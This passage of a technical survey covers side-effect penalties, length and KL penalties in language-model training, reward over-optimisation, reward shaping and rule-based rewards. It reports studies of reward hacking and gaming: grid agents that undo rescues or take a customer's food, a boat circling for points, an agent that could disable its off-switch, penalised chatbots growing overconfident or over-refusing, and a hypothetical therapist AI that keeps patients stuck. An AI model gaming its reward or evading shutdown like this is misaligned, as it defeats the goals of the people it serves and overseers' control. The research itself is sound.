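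In most of Turner and colleagues' experiments with this penalty, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer score on any side goal. Every Q_i(s, a) was therefore 0, the fraction was 1, and reaching the goal earned 1 − λ. At their default of λ = 0.67, the agent gained 0.33 by finishing. When λ was above 1, finishing earned a negative reward, and the agent never reached the goal.

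### The rescued vase

In another experiment, Krakovna and colleagues placed a vase on a conveyor belt that would carry it off the end and break it. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. They used an inaction baseline, the state that would have existed if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase breaks in that state, so an agent that saves it keeps incurring a penalty as long as the vase stays intact.

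For example, suppose the penalty for the difference is 15 points (1 per step for 15 steps) if the agent keeps the vase safe, but 3 points if it soon puts the vase back and lets it break.

| Behaviour | Total with these penalties | Penalties a tenth as large | Penalties 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save it and keep it safe | 35 | 48.5 | −250 |
| Save it, then put it back | 47 | 49.7 | −10 |

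The designer wants the agent to pick up the vase and not put it back, but no positive penalty coefficient makes this optimal. Putting the vase back loses no task reward and always reduces the penalty, so lowering the coefficient only makes the advantage of putting it back smaller. A high enough coefficient makes the agent leave the vase alone from the start. Below that point, the agent picks up the vase to earn the task reward and puts it back to reduce the penalty, though neither term alone would give it a reason to do both.

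This is known as offsetting, and it appeared in the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight coefficients from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one for each penalty. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the undesired one, relative reachability with discounting (γ below 1) scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Offsetting disappeared when they set γ to 1 and penalised only losses of reachability, because the agent could always return a rescued vase to the belt, so rescuing it carried no penalty.

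### Stopping other people's changes

Comparing the world with its starting state avoids the vase problem, since the vase was intact at the start. But this comparison also penalises the agent for changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a square elsewhere in the room, and it could get there just as quickly whether or not it touched the dish.

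Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists. If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent is penalised for this loss. Agents with this baseline removed the dish from the belt and scored 0, under both relative reachability and attainable utility, while the agent without a penalty scored 0.8. Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour in a different grid, where the agent blocked a moving pallet from reaching a person.

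*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later introduced a formal test for interference, as this behaviour is called. The test sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the added term. If some policy then scores higher than the default course of action, such as doing nothing, the added term gives the agent a reason to interfere. In the restaurant, taking the dish scores higher than standing still, so the starting-state penalty fails the test.

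If a penalty term passes this test with inaction as the default, inaction minimises it by construction. The agent then acts only because of the task reward, and it will stop acting if the penalty's coefficient is too high. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest coefficient that still let the agent complete its task.

### Comparing one step at a time

Turner and colleagues solved both problems with a stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, they compare the result of the agent's action with what would have happened if it had done nothing for that step only. The agent is penalised once for saving the vase, at the same moment it collects the reward. From then on, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would count as a new change. The customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent acts on a given step, so the agent isn't penalised for the meal.

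The results for discounted relative reachability in the 2018 experiments were as follows.

| Baseline | Vase on the belt | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Keeps the vase safe | Takes the customer's food |
| Inaction since the start | Puts the vase back | Leaves the food alone |
| Inaction for one step | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves the food alone |

The agents acted in tiny grid worlds with hand-written rewards and had a perfect simulator to predict the results of inaction. The results are good evidence that each baseline can create the incentive in question, but much weaker evidence that the stepwise baseline would work in a house or an office.

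The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline already includes the break. Turner and colleagues describe a case where an agent can disable its off-switch. Comparing only one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, whereas comparing with actually being shut down would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their setting of γ = 0.996. The remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent made each choice and then did nothing for several steps, and to compare those futures. With these simulations, the agent did not disable the off-switch.

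Even this can fail when the agent needs to clean up after itself. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door behind it. The agent receives a penalty for opening the door because the simulation predicts the broken vase. That penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, because once it is outside, the vase will break by default. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

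But that baseline also gives the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that closing the door and returning the vase are both offsetting, and that existing baselines either encourage both or discourage both. A penalty on change doesn't contain the information that opening the door was only a means to the task, while saving the vase was its purpose.

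One proposed fix is to keep rewarding the agent while the task remains complete, so it would lose reward by returning the vase. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this may also outweigh the penalty for real damage. Some tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They regarded offsetting as an unsolved problem.

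Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If a car on a winding road crashes when its driving system does nothing, the baseline is a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats adds no penalty. Someone has to specify a safer default, such as following the road, which requires task-specific knowledge.

Lindner and colleagues identify a further difficulty in environments where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. Any movement may eventually change the weather, so an agent that predicts consequences in detail will find that the results of almost every action differ greatly from those of inaction. The agent does nothing unless λ is small, in which case the penalty may no longer prevent real harm, because the measure doesn't distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues expect better prediction to make the problem worse.

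More recent work has tried to choose the penalty coefficient λ automatically. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from attainable utility preservation and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could help when the right coefficient exists but nobody knows it. If an agent saves a vase and then breaks it at every coefficient low enough to let it act, the designer has to change the baseline or the task reward instead.

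## What do penalties do to language models trained on a learned reward?

Developers training chatbots most often add a length penalty or a KL penalty. The length penalty usually makes answers shorter, and the KL penalty usually keeps the policy closer to the model it started from. Whether either one makes the answers better is much less clear.

### How much of the reward was length

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the gain from reward training came from length by sorting responses into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after training within each band. Responses in the same band are nearly the same length, so extra length can explain very little of the improvement there. Improvement within bands made up only about 2% of the total gain on open-ended questions, 27% on conversations, and 53% on technical questions, where the starting model's answers were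 already close to the length limit.

They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. An automated judge preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the policies trained on the learned reward. Any preference the judge has for long answers can't fully explain these results. On the open-ended questions, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only training did, but won only 48% of comparisons.

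If nearly all of the available reward comes from length, a length penalty leaves the policy with little to learn. When Singhal and colleagues added their penalty, the reward did not rise during training on two of the three datasets. On the third, the penalty reduced the average length from 94 tokens to 72, compared with 59 before any reward training. The judge preferred the unpenalised policy's answers 56% of the time on that dataset.

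A fixed penalty per token also matches the length bias only if that bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose steeply with length among short responses, flattened among longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly at the end. A penalty large enough to cancel the bias in short responses will therefore be too large for long ones.

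### Shorter answers with more confidence and more mistakes

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a length penalty shortens answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent open reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, here four. The length penalty was λ points per hundred tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run.

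They then gave the trained models 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The models answered in their own words and stated how likely they were to be right, and another language model marked the answers. The models also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
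| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The heavily penalised models were wrong more often, and their stated confidence was a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

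The unpenalised runs show that the penalty, rather than reward training alone, caused this. They used the same starting model, reward model, prompts and number of steps, and differed only in λ. Their confidence and accuracy ended almost exactly where the starting model's had been. At λ = 8, the changes in confidence, TriviaQA accuracy, calibration error and AUROC were all statistically significant. The size of the fall in accuracy is much less certain, since the 95% interval for 0.41 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

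Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern reward bias substitution. The designer removes one unwanted feature from the reward, and the policy shifts towards another. Their explanation is that models hedge when they are uncertain, so deleting a hedge both shortens the answer and raises its score from a reward model that prefers confidence.

This doesn't explain why the unpenalised policy kept its hedges, since dropping them would have raised its reward at λ = 0 too. The reward model may also have rewarded length, so that the extra words partly made up for the reward lost by sounding less confident, and the penalty cancelled that compensation. The experiment doesn't settle this, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended on confidence in the trained policies' answers. They suggest such a test as a next step. They also measured stated probability on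 trivia questions, which may not track how much a model hedges in ordinary prose.

The explanation also covers only the smaller part of the result. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points at λ = 0 and by 43 at λ = 8. Of those 19 extra points, 4 came from higher confidence, which dropping hedges would explain, and 15 came from lower accuracy, which it wouldn't. The steady MMLU scores suggest that the decline was specific to free-form answers rather than a general loss of knowledge. An independent audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite found that the same reward model favours invented supporting details and made-up quotations. Training a policy towards those habits might well make it less accurate, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

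The size of the penalty matters too. Reward training without the penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because training capped them at 256 tokens. At λ = 4 the average was 188 tokens, slightly below the starting model's 192, so the penalty had already cancelled the increase. The signs of overconfidence at that setting were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The harm was clear at λ = 8, where answers were considerably shorter than the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the unclear result at λ = 4 to having only four seeds. Another possible explanation is that most of the harm came from a penalty larger than the bias it was meant to cancel. More seeds at small values of λ would help distinguish these explanations.

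### Does the same thing happen elsewhere?

The experiment used one small model, one reward model, one set of prompts and one form of penalty. It shows that a length penalty can cause this substitution under fairly ordinary training conditions, but not how often that happens or whether larger models respond the same way.

The nearest comparison is an experiment by Miao and others (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues describe. It applied a length penalty of the same general form to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The quality of the penalised policies still declined late in training. The remaining fault was excessive caution, nearly the opposite of overconfidence, with the models refusing requests they should have answered. Miao's team gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare how often penalised and unpenalised policies refused, so this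 is weaker evidence. If it holds up, a designer can't assume that every length penalty pushes models towards confidence. The direction may depend on the reward model's other biases.

A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. But when the researchers asked the models from their training experiment "are you sure?" after a correct answer, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the models gave in. The starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers under this pressure, so there was limited room for it to get worse, and giving in to a challenge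 isn't the same behaviour as endorsing someone's conduct.

### The KL penalty and over-optimisation

All twelve of those runs also had a KL penalty (β = 0.02), which didn't prevent the loss of accuracy. The KL penalty's optimum is the reference model, so it reduces the effect of any reward that favours some answers over others, whether or not those answers are better.

Unless the reward is the same for every answer, no finite penalty weight β keeps the policy exactly at the reference model. Near that model, the penalty grows with the square of the distance moved, while the reward grows roughly in proportion to the distance, so a small enough step towards higher reward always adds more reward than penalty.

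In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether this protects against errors in the reward. Human ratings are expensive to collect, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, fitted smaller reward models to the labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. As training went on, the policy's score on the small model kept rising, while its gold score rose at first and then fell, a decline known as over-optimisation.

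If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed the formula

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The score is back at its starting level when log d = a/b, which means d is e times as large as at the peak and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large. A policy that goes far enough past the peak ends up worse than it began. Gao and colleagues caution that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point.

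They then varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the coefficient. A larger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would have. This helps if the policy would otherwise have gone past the peak and hurts if it hadn't reached the peak. A designer without a gold model has to guess which is the case.

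At the same distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the small reward model than policies trained without it, but no better on the gold reward model, so the learned score overstated their quality by more. Gao and colleagues therefore left the KL penalty out of their other experiments. They also warned that the finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings. The experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, with a reward model in place of people.

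The KL penalty was more helpful on the conversation dataset when Singhal and colleagues trained policies using a reward based only on length. The policy trained with the penalty won 64% of comparisons against the starting model, with answers averaging 98 tokens, while the one trained without it won 51%, with answers averaging 163 tokens. They suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely have written, so the policy reached the target length with more descriptive text.

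Tripling the penalty coefficient for policies trained on the learned reward cut the average answer to open-ended questions from 230 tokens to 120. But on all three datasets, the judge preferred answers from the policy with the weaker penalty 55% to 57% of the time. The stronger penalty had limited improvements as well as extra length.

Neither kind of penalty prevented over-optimisation in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates in these methods followed the same curve as Gao and colleagues' gold scores. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models restricted to a smaller KL divergence, relied more on simple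 features such as length. A tight KL limit may therefore encourage a policy to use the small change it is allowed on whatever raises its score most easily.

A 2025 study by Ye and others, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that the best penalty coefficient depends strongly on how reliable the feedback is. When feedback is noisy, a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation also blocks the large changes needed to correct mistakes the starting model already makes.

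### Why closeness is a poor guide to quality

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, use examples to show why the KL penalty has this difficulty. They looked for answers on which the reward model and the starting model strongly disagreed. In one case, a user asked how to hide violent acts from the police, and the reply urged the user to find other ways to deal with anger. The reward model scored this reply at 3.48, and the starting model gave it a log-probability of −462. Another reply, which explained how to conceal the dumping of toxic chemicals, had a score of 3.91 and a log-probability of −412.

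The reference model was unlikely to write either reply, and the reward model favoured both. The reward model was right about the first, which was safe, and wrong about the second, which involved a type of harm absent from both models' training data. A KL penalty discourages both replies because the reference model gave them low probabilities, and those probabilities don't show which reply is safe. If training raised both replies to the same probability, the penalty would even be slightly larger for the safe one, because it started from a lower probability.

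Liu and colleagues propose sending such disagreements between the reward and the reference model to human raters and then retraining the reward model. They report better results on two tasks, even when the original reward was biased. A KL penalty, by contrast, applies the same coefficient to every disagreement.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

A policy can sometimes earn a very high reward while barely moving from the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this by treating the learned reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. As t grows, the chance of an error above t falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e⁻ᵗ, if the distribution is light-tailed, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

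Suppose the reference model's answers earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail, and that these high rewards are all errors. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more, because it earns at least t with probability 10/t. The table gives the KL divergence for this case and for a light-tailed one, where the original probability is e⁻ᵗ. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance.

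| Reward level t | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can keep its gain of 10 points while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. It does this by behaving like the reference model almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with an extremely high score. Both terms of the objective are then nearly as good as they could be, but the answers are no better than before training. With a light tail, the same gain always requires about 10 units of KL divergence, so the penalty restrains the policy.

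Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any chosen average reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy exceeds that reward while staying below that divergence. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

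The theorem shows that bad policies of this kind exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. Bounding the reward for each answer rules out the failure, but capping the policy's average reward doesn't, because once the average is near the cap, the easiest way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence.

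They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards of 16,000 responses written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. For one of the models, it was less clear whether the rewards of random token strings were light-tailed. They then searched directly for text with extreme scores. A policy that output the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. These models therefore seem safe from this failure, though two models from 2024 or earlier are a small sample.

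The light-tailed case is only partly reassuring, because real errors aren't independent of quality. For example, a reward model's error grows with answer length, and longer answers are sometimes better. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

### Measuring distance differently

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also try to keep the trained policy near a starting policy, but they measure distance differently. A flawed reward looks reasonable to its designer, they argue, because it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour the designer has seen. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when cars drive in the usual way. Optimising speed can break that correlation and make journeys longer than before. Laidlaw and colleagues define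 reward hacking as this kind of fall below the starting policy's true reward.

They prove that a policy's improvement in true reward has a guaranteed minimum, which depends on its learned reward and its chi-squared divergence from the starting policy:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The chi-squared divergence divides by the original probability, so it becomes very large when an extremely rare answer becomes an occasional one. In the heavy-tailed example above, the KL divergence shrinks as the policy moves to rarer and more extreme answers, while the chi-squared divergence grows. But if the original probability were 1/t¹·⁵ instead of 1/t³, rewards would vary so widely that the chi-squared divergence for the same change would also shrink towards zero.

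Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, but a small change in one action can lead an agent into situations that the starting policy would never have reached. They therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. This matters mainly for agents. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt in a fixed set, the two comparisons are nearly the same, so the switch from KL to chi-squared is the important change.

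Laidlaw and colleagues tested their chi-squared penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training. They report that it gave a higher true reward than the standard KL penalty in these settings and was often less sensitive to the choice of coefficient. But the coefficient their theory recommends depends on how strongly the learned reward correlates with the true one, and a designer needs some reliable judgements of quality to estimate that correlation. The penalty is also lowest at the starting policy, so it still penalizes good changes as well as bad ones.

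## Can a term be added without moving the optimum?

An added reward leaves the optimum where it was if every policy collects the same total from it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that a designer can build such rewards for almost any task. They are useful for rewarding partial progress, as Popov and colleagues did with the Lego bricks, but they can't correct a reward whose optimum is the wrong behaviour, because that requires moving the optimum.

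### Potential-based shaping

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it goes back.

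Adding up the extra rewards over T steps, with discounting, gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The potential of every other state between the first and the last cancels in the same way. If the task goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

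Suppose an agent starts in state A and can move back and forth between A and a halfway state B. From B it can also step to the goal, C, which gives 10 points and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, going straight to C is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. To encourage progress, the designer might add 3 points for each arrival at B, or use potentials of 1 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. With these potentials, the step from A to B adds 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, and the step back subtracts 3.1.

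| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 3 points per arrival at B | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to C | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Walk between A and B forever | 0 | 15.8 | −1 |

The plain bonus makes walking back and forth the best policy. The potentials lower both totals by the same amount, 1, which is the potential of A. The agent still receives an immediate reward for its first step in the right direction.

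Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular environment. In this example, a plain bonus of up to about 2.1 points would leave going straight to C as the best policy, but the designer would have to know the goal reward and the layout to work that out.

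Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe a chess program that earns 1 for a win, plus 0.1 for capturing a pawn and 0.5 for capturing a queen. The capture rewards can change the best way to play, since the program might prolong a game to take more pieces. In a potential-based version, the program would receive 0.5 for taking the queen and lose the same amount when the game ended.

### What a potential can't correct

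Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, so it can't correct a bias in the original reward. If a reward model scores padded answers above concise ones, the shaped reward will too. The method suits a designer who trusts the original reward but gets it too rarely to learn from. A designer who adds a length penalty to a biased reward model doesn't trust the reward and needs the ranking to change.

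The proof also concerns the best policy, which training may not reach. Shaping changes which actions earn reward early, so it can change which policy an unfinished training run produces.

Shaping changes nothing in the usual set-up for language models. The model takes a single step from the prompt x to a finished response, and the finished response has zero potential, so shaping adds the same reward, −Φ(x), to every response to that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this kind of shift has no effect, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average.

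Treating each token as a separate step doesn't help. Suppose the designer sets the potential of unfinished text to −λ times its length, with no discounting. The model loses λ points for each token, but the finished response must have a potential of zero, so the last step gives back all the points lost. If it didn't, the total would be −λ times the length, which is an ordinary length penalty.

### Paying for the means

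OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that earned rewards for progress and didn't lose them when it circled back. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players would say the aim is to finish quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the game to test its agents and assumed a high score would mean good racing. One agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

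If the reward had come from a potential that rose along the course, circling would have earned no net reward, because the boat would have lost on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. But the game gave no reward for finishing, so a potential alone would have left no incentive to circle or to finish.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. But feedback can reintroduce the same problem, as it did with the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm even a small learned reward for the means to a goal can do.

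The example has three states. The agent is usually in a common state, where its reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the means state, where its reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal state, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 points at the means (M/20, the proportion Marklund and colleagues use). Full rounds then earn 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the means forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

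The 5 points are worth more to the agent than the 100, because it can collect the 5 at every step and the 100 only once in 102 steps. By the condition that Marklund and colleagues derive in an extended version, any learned reward above 0.99 at the means would keep the agent there.

They prove a more general result for learned rewards that mix the true reward with a state's value, meaning the future reward a good policy can expect from that state. However small the weight on value, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a weight of 10%, M above 900 and ε below 1/30 are sufficient.

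Raters can produce such a reward without making a mistake. If they compare single steps by where each one leads, the usual fitting formula, given unlimited data, produces a learned reward equal to the value plus a constant. In the three-state example, this reward traps the agent for almost any worthwhile goal. As a possible remedy, Van Roy describes a formula that scores a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, with both learned from the raters' choices.

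The same value would do no harm if used as a potential. An agent that stayed at the means would gain no potential and keep losing 1 point per step. Adding this potential to the true reward scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and others, who noted that such scores preserve the best policies. Agents trained on learned approximations of these scores still did poorly, so the guarantee may not hold when the approximations contain errors.

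The problem is most likely when the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat. One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. The learned reward would probably credit the system for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, an early stage of treatment. A cured patient stops coming, so the system would earn more reward by repeating that stage indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect that a provider would notice and fix this, but that the system might then get stuck repeating another intermediate step. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they think real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition, so it is unclear how common the problem is outside video games.

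### Fitting the weights of written rules

A designer who does want to move the optimum can choose the weights of the added terms by checking how the total ranks some sample answers. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted more precise control than raters had given them. Some raters, for example, favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users elsewhere.

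They started with a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness and added a weighted sum of written rules:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i$$

Most of the features φᵢ are probabilities that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A second language model estimates them. The sum has between 18 and 23 features, depending on how the chatbot should respond.

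To fit the weights wᵢ, Mu and colleagues generated sets of responses whose correct order they already knew. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, a set might contain a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. They fitted the weights so that the total reward, including the reward model's part, would rank the responses correctly.

Made-up scores show why the reward model's part matters.

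| Response | Reward model | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Judgemental refusal | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Forbidden content | 6 | −5 | 1 |

If a designer had set the penalty for forbidden content at 2 points without looking at the reward model, that response would still have ranked first, with a score of 4. The fitted weights, like any fixed coefficient, depend on the scale of the reward model's scores, so a new reward model needs a new fit.

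Mu and colleagues evaluated chatbots with an F1 score, which is high only if a chatbot is both safe and useful. A chatbot trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8. Adding the rules raised the score by just 1.3 points, to 97.1. Training on human safety data instead lowered it to 91.7, apparently because the chatbot refused too many safe requests.

The method depends on the model that judges the statements. Accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest of four models to 94% for the largest. The researchers measured accuracy on the same 518 hand-labelled responses they had used to tune the judge's instructions, so it could be lower on new text. The fit also ensures a good ranking only for responses like the generated ones, and a policy may learn to write different ones. If the policy drops useful caveats, for example, no weight will correct this unless someone has written a statement about caveats.

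### Rescaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

With a subtracted length penalty, a bad answer gains as much from being short as a good one does. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, propose a method called GR3 that multiplies the reward instead:

$$\hat R = R \times \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the length of the response, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the discount. With α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A response with a reward of 0 gets 0 at any length, so it gains nothing by being short.

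The optimum still moves. With α = 0.33, the reward for an answer 1.5 times the average length falls from 0.9 to 0.60, while the reward for an answer half the average length falls from 0.8 to 0.69.

Multiplication also makes the reward's zero point matter. Shrinking a negative reward raises it, so the longest of several equally bad answers would score best. Adding the same amount to every reward makes the length discount larger, but has no effect on a subtracted penalty. Li and colleagues avoid negative values in their chat experiments by comparing each answer's score with that of a reference answer and squeezing the difference into the range from 0 to 1. Their claim that multiplication suits any reward scale is therefore too strong.

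They trained two chat models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with ordinary GRPO and with GR3. Automated judges scored the answers on two benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
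| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

GR3 kept the gains from training while avoiding most or all of the extra length. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, but the Arena-Hard-Auto scores aren't. If the Arena-Hard-Auto judge is biased towards long answers, its scores favour ordinary GRPO, and GR3's small lead on the 8B model understates its advantage.

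For these chat models α was only 0.00133, so an answer of twice the average length lost about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. Such a small discount can matter because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread. When the answers in a group have nearly equal rewards, differences in length largely determine which ones training reinforces. This would also explain why responses grew longer early in training and then shorter, as rewards rose and the gaps between them narrowed.

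Making α tiny doesn't protect every good answer. Li and colleagues prove that when nearly all the answers in a group have the top reward, training does not reinforce at least one of them, and that this affects the longest answers, even if their extra length is useful. They therefore protect only the typical case, using a short trial at the start of training to look for the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always stays at or above the group's average.

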